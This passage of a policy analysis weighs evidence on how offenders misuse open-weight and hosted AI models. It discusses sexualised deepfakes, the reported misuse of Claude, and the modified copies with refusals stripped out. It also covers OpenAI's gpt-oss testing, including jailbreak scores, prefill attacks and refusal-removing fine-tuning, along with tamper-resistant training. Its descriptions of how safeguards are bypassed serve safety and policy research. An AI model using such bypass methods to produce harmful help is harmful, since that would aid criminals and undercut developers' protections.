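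Sexualised images of real people are the clearest evidence that ease of use matters. In 2023, a forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues point out that nobody could charge for these pictures if every customer could make them alone, and suggest tracking such prices to measure how well safeguards work. In early 2026, users of xAI's Grok image generator began making sexualised pictures of real people inside a mainstream app. They needed no special skill or modified model, and the outcry included calls to ban the whole platform.

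Grok's image generator is a closed product, so the case can't show how people choose between ways around an open-weight model's safeguards. But it supports the assumption that many people who won't take an extra step will misuse a tool they already have. An open-weight model behind a popular app could fail in the same way.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude models to attack organisations and steal data. Dupont and colleagues note that Claude's false statements hindered the attackers. Hughes and colleagues add that the attackers used Claude to run common hacking tools at a larger scale, and cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. Claude's weights aren't public, so outsiders could influence it only through its inputs. The attackers were well-resourced professionals, so we can't infer from their choice what novices would do, but beginners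 aren't the only people who use prompt-based methods.

### What the record misses

Anthropic could describe that campaign because it took place on Anthropic's own service. Leading providers have also reported criminals and governments using their models for spam, phishing and disinformation. No company can write such a report about a model running on a stranger's computer. The security company ThreatDown makes this point about modified copies, which it says people downloaded more than 22 million times in one 30-day period in 2026. Even allowing for automated downloads, that is a lot of activity, and there is almost no record of what the copies were used for.

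Suppose $n_h$ offenders use hosted models and $n_l$ use downloaded ones, and investigators notice a share $d_h$ of the first group and $d_l$ of the second. The record will then show the two groups in the ratio

$$\frac{n_h\,d_h}{n_l\,d_l}.$$

If investigators notice one in five offenders who use hosted models but only one in a hundred who use downloaded ones, equal numbers of each would produce a record with 20 hosted cases for every downloaded one. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but we would expect hosted models to dominate the record even if offenders used both kinds equally.

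This problem affects the evidence from sellers less. Every seller has to advertise, so researchers are about as likely to find a service that runs on one kind of model as on the other. That makes the nine services from 2023 more useful as evidence than their number suggests. They don't tell us about people who download a modified copy for their own use, since those people have no reason to advertise.

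Forum discussions are biased towards methods that often fail, because someone whose jailbreak stops working every week has more to post about than someone with a working modified copy. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a steady fall in talk about AI-written articles may mean that the method had become routine, and the same could be true of modified copies. But they also argue that any technique that really helped criminals would have led to guides, tools and services for sale on the forums, and they saw few signs of that up to mid-2026.

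Both studies also miss some offenders. Hughes and colleagues used forums that anyone can join, which leaves out closed groups and people who act alone. Dupont and colleagues included invitation-only forums but excluded discussions about making pornography or sexual images without consent, where casual misuse may be most common. Some posters were probably undercover security analysts, and neither study tried to establish whether a poster had committed a crime.

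Security companies have a different incentive, because they sell protection against the threats they describe. Hughes and colleagues warn that these companies gain from presenting small experiments as a major trend. Their reports therefore tend to exaggerate the total amount of misuse, and they could overstate either route's share of it, depending on which is more newsworthy that year.

### Whether easier routes reach more offenders

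There is moderate evidence that more offenders use low-skill methods than high-skill ones. Almost none of the misuse researchers have observed required the user to change a model's weights. Users asked plainly, reworded a request, pasted in a jailbreak or paid someone else for access.

But this doesn't show that more offenders use prompts than modified copies. Using a modified copy also takes little skill, and investigators are least likely to see it. Most of the jailbreaks on record targeted closed models, whose users couldn't alter the weights. The only cases in which an offender could have chosen either method on the same open-weight model are the Mixtral version of WormGPT, the offline jailbreaks on the forums and perhaps some of the 201 servers. People used prompts in all of these cases, but researchers found the cases by looking at prompts.

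Forum members talk more about answer quality, hardware costs and the risk of attracting the police than about skill, so skill may not drive the choice between hosted and downloaded models either. Quality and hardware costs have kept many of them on hosted models, where they can only work through prompts, while the risk of police attention pushes careful offenders towards downloaded ones. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are approaching the hacking ability of the leading closed ones. If that continues, offenders will have less reason to put up with jailbreaks that stop working after a week.

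The balance between system prompts and modified models may already have shifted. Most of the detailed evidence dates from before the automated removal tool appeared in late 2025. 10a Labs has since found hundreds of malicious applications built around modified models, but it searched only for such models, so its results can't show how many similar applications rely on a system prompt instead. Repeating the 2023 exercise, in which researchers bought the services on sale and checked what each one ran on, would answer the question far better than another count of downloads.

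## What developers, safety institutes and regulators treat as the main threat

Developers must decide whether to release a model's weights before anyone knows how offenders will use the model. The tests they run, and the results they treat as decisive, show which threats they take seriously. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it published results from testing the models against harmful prompts, and separate measurements of what the larger model could do after OpenAI staff had removed its refusals.

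### How OpenAI tested the released models

The tests of the released models covered harmful requests, known jailbreaks and conflicting instructions. The table gives the share of cases in which OpenAI judged the model's behavior safe, with its closed model o4-mini for comparison.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 97.9% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
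| Known jailbreaks, violence | 98.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Harder conversations, non-violent crime | 69.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% |
| Harder conversations, violent crime | 81.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Obeying the system prompt over a user's trick | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |

Both gpt-oss models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini did. But a developer can train against jailbreaks it already knows, and OpenAI reports no test of prefills. Struppek and colleagues later used prefills to get harmful answers from both models to at least 99% of their requests. A score near 98% on known jailbreaks is therefore evidence of how well a model resists an app user who pastes in an old jailbreak, but very weak evidence of how well it resists someone running it at home.

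The harder conversations are more like real use and usually have several turns. On non-violent crime, the gpt-oss models gave unsafe answers about a third of the time. OpenAI deliberately made this set difficult because its recent models score almost perfectly on the older one, so the figure doesn't show how often the models give unsafe answers in everyday use.

The tests of conflicting instructions address a different threat. A company that hosts gpt-oss can let its business customers add their own instructions to every message a user sends, and a customer could use this to get around the safeguards. OpenAI therefore trained the models to put the host's instructions first, the business customer's second and the user's third. This protects only against people who can't change the weights, since anyone running the model on their own hardware can write all three sets of instructions.

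The gpt-oss models did worse than o4-mini on most of these tests. OpenAI concludes that rules in the system prompt may be less effective at preventing jailbreaks of gpt-oss. It points out that businesses can fine-tune the models to resist the jailbreaks they encounter, which is true, but a small company with a chatbot on its website may never do that work.

### Why OpenAI judged the release by an altered model

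Determined attackers could remove gpt-oss-120b's refusals after release, so Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without damage to its general abilities. The team also made one version better at biology and another better at hacking.

Refusals can make a model's test scores misleading. Human experts score about 20% on a biology test made up of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it scored higher than the experts.

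The altered model did less well at practical laboratory work. It stayed below the median expert score of 42% on a test of finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures. It also works only with text, so it is less useful to someone who needs help interpreting what they see in the laboratory.

The hacking results were different because the original model never refused the test tasks. Removing refusals therefore did not improve its scores, and the extra training raised them only slightly, within the margin of error. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. The model's competence was the limit on these tasks, so neither prompt resistance nor protecting the weights would have changed the result.

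The logic of the release decision is roughly as follows. Let $K$ be the model's dangerous ability once it no longer refuses, and $T$ the level at which OpenAI rates its capability as High. For biology, $T$ is the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The condition for release is

$$K < T.$$

This condition doesn't include the refusal rate, so better refusals can't make an unacceptable model acceptable. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below the High level in biology and hacking.

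OpenAI still trained the models to refuse some requests. It wanted them to follow its safety policies by default, while the companies that build on them make their own decisions. It also told those companies that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections of its own services. The refusals are probably meant to protect people who use the models as supplied, including in apps whose makers add no safeguards, and OpenAI's approach doesn't assume they would stop a determined attacker.

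The two measures also deal with different harms. A model can be well below $T$ and still write convincing threats or fraudulent emails. The condition $K < T$ wouldn't prevent its release, so refusals are the main protection the developer can build in against these uses. OpenAI's documents therefore support the weakest-link view only for catastrophic misuse.

### Objections to this method

Real attackers might get more out of the model than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple. For example, they didn't restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. But they simulated a well-funded attacker and used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match.

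OpenAI also sought outside reviews of the method from METR and SecureBio, two organisations that test AI models, and from the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For instance, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting and separated failures caused by refusal from other failures. It declined to use a more elaborate way of running the model for every test because it expected little gain.

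Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with rival models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. They emphasized this comparison more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing the weights. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological risk from open-weight models but didn't substantially advance what such models could do.

When the rival models refused, the researchers used jailbreak prompts and repeated attempts rather than fine-tuning them, so even specialists with plenty of computing power found a configuration-level change good enough for part of the work. Fine-tuning might have made the rivals more capable, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little.

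But many small additions can produce a large one. If $c_0$ is the ability of today's best open-weight model and each new release adds $\varepsilon$, then after $n$ releases the best model has ability

$$c_n = c_0 + n\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the danger level is 20 points above today's best model and each release adds two. Each release looks harmless compared with the one before, but the tenth reaches the danger level. Wallace and colleagues warn developers about this problem and suggest also considering a model's absolute risk. In the terms used above, a developer has to check that $K < T$ even when a rival has already released a model that is nearly as capable.

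The method also gives little guidance on what to do when a model fails the test. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the High level. They suggest research into making models resist harmful fine-tuning, and better defences in society against biological and cyber threats. Until models can resist such fine-tuning, a developer that applies the condition strictly would have to keep the weights of models at that level private, however well they resisted prompts.

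### What other developers have tested

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Only the report on OpenAI's gpt-oss described tests of what the model could do after somebody had altered it. The other nine included the reports on Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Six of the ten reports mentioned removing unsafe material from the training data, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or releasing the model in stages.

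Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have run tests without reporting them. Their count also leaves out ordinary prompt tests, so it can't show whether these developers considered prompts the greater threat. It does show that, for most popular models, the developer had published no evidence about what happens when somebody removes the refusals.

At least one later release followed OpenAI's example. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes how the American company Thinking Machines assessed its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its own staff tested the models' dangerous knowledge, their responses to direct harmful requests and their behaviour when using tools. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in biological, chemical and nuclear subjects. The company also fine-tuned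 its models to find out what they could do in the worst case.

Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is again a comparison with rivals, so the problem of many small additions applies too. The company calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation or ability to handle images and sound might make harmful abilities easier to use. OpenAI's condition leaves out how many people can use a model, which can differ greatly between two models with the same $K$.

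For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. A developer might begin with a monitored service, then let customers fine-tune the model on the company's machines, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. This would give security teams time to use the model to find and fix flaws. The company accepts that each step also gives more people a chance to misuse the model, and says the steps must move fast enough for the defenders' work to stay useful. In the first stage, nobody outside the company can change the weights, so prompts would be the main route to misuse and resistance to them would matter a great deal.

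Meta has published less specific information about Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model it released in August 2026. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta evaluated the model under its own safety framework for open-weight models. Outsiders can't tell from that statement whether Meta tried changing the prompts, the weights or both. This matters because people who run the model at home can change either, and Meta compressed it from more than 55 gigabytes to under 20 so that it would run on a single consumer graphics card.

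Government testers have also concentrated on ability, as UK AISI and CAISI did when they assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on hacking tasks.

### What researchers want developers to test

Casper and colleagues published their survey in March 2026. Its 22 authors include four researchers at UK AISI and one at Hugging Face. They ask for more work on five kinds of safeguard that matter particularly for open-weight models and that a user can't easily switch off: filtering training data, tamper-resistant training, tests of altered models, staged release, and methods for tracing a model's origin.

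Because of this choice, the survey contains little about resistance to prompts. Jailbreaks affect open and closed models alike, so Casper and colleagues left out ordinary refusal training and prompt-based tests, though they add that these measures may still be crucial. The survey therefore isn't evidence that prompt resistance doesn't matter.

Casper and colleagues' main complaint about current tests is that no standard exists for testing altered models. Developers can miss dangerous abilities, or add superficial safeguards that do well on a narrow test. They want researchers to study other changes besides fine-tuning, because compressing a model, merging it with another or deleting parts of it can also weaken its safety. They also say that some large developers of open-weight models use legal terms or technical barriers that obstruct outsiders' safety research.

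The survey includes a serious objection to its own programme, which is that tamper resistance may never be a meaningful barrier. Researchers often report that tamper-resistant training withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues know of no such method that has withstood more than several hundred fine-tuning steps when independent researchers attacked it. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The survey also leaves open whether the difficulty of finding training data would slow attackers down.

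They answer that each safeguard is imperfect but that several together can reduce risk substantially. The experiments described earlier only partly support this. Data filtering and circuit breaking protected against different attacks, but some models that resisted a prefill or ablation fairly well on its own failed when researchers combined the two attacks. Developers have to test whether two safeguards reinforce each other.

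Struppek and colleagues urge developers to prioritise defences against prefills, partly because open-weight models are catching up with closed ones, which makes any weakness in their safeguards matter more. The case for this priority is weaker because many of the same models also exist as modified copies with their safety training removed. These copies aren't always as good, which partly answers the objection. The prefilled gpt-oss model, for example, usually gave better answers than its modified copy.

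The two groups aren't really opponents, because Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI co-wrote both papers, and FAR.AI also produced *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which tests altered models.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which recommends testing prompts, internal activity and weights before release, argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to alter its weights at all. A defender of OpenAI's method could reply that one thorough test of altered weights makes the others unnecessary. To see when this is right, let $H_p$, $H_i$ and $H_w$ be the harmful help an attacker can get by changing the prompt, the internal activity or the weights. The worst case from a single kind of attack is

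$$\max(H_p,\; H_i,\; H_w).$$

Testing the weights alone is enough if $H_w$ is the largest. It probably was for gpt-oss, because the altered model almost never refused, so a prefill could hardly reduce refusals further. This is less certain for a model with tamper-resistant training, since a generic prefill beat ablation on one protected Qwen model in Kuo and colleagues' experiments. Developers can therefore rely less on testing the weights alone as they get better at protecting them.

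Testing everything takes time and money. Casper and colleagues say that nobody can try every possible alteration, since even a standard fine-tuning attack has many variants, and researchers don't yet know which tests are redundant. They hope that large comparisons of attacks and defences will identify a smaller set of tests. This is less of a problem for prefills, which a developer can test without training anything.

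### Duties for companies that host models

Some hosting companies run a model for customers, while others store its files for people to download. The two kinds of company control different ways of getting around the safeguards.

A company that runs a model controls both what customers can enter and which version they use. The legal obligations that CTC at West Point proposes for such companies could therefore cover both configuration-level changes and altered weights. According to Casper and colleagues' survey, UK AISI discussed measures including identity checks and the withdrawal of models found to be hazardous in a 2025 document on open-weight models.

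The main objection to placing duties on hosting companies is that anyone who already has a model's weights can run it without a host. Casper and colleagues accept this, but they say that ending a hosting service can still make a model much less accessible. This is most plausible for the largest models, which few people can run at home. The duties would achieve much less for a model designed for a home computer, such as Muse Glimmer.

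A company that hosts model files cannot control the prompts people use after downloading them. It could remove modified copies, but it would first have to find them. Casper and colleagues say that working out which models on a site such as Hugging Face were derived from which others would take millions of comparisons with current methods. Hidden marks that identify a model can also become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning or merging.

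Checking whether two particular models are related takes much less work than comparing every file on a platform with every other, so a law could require platforms only to investigate specific complaints. But a shared origin wouldn't prove that anyone had removed the refusals, because harmless customised versions are also derived from the original model. The platform would still have to run the suspected copy and see whether it refuses harmful requests.
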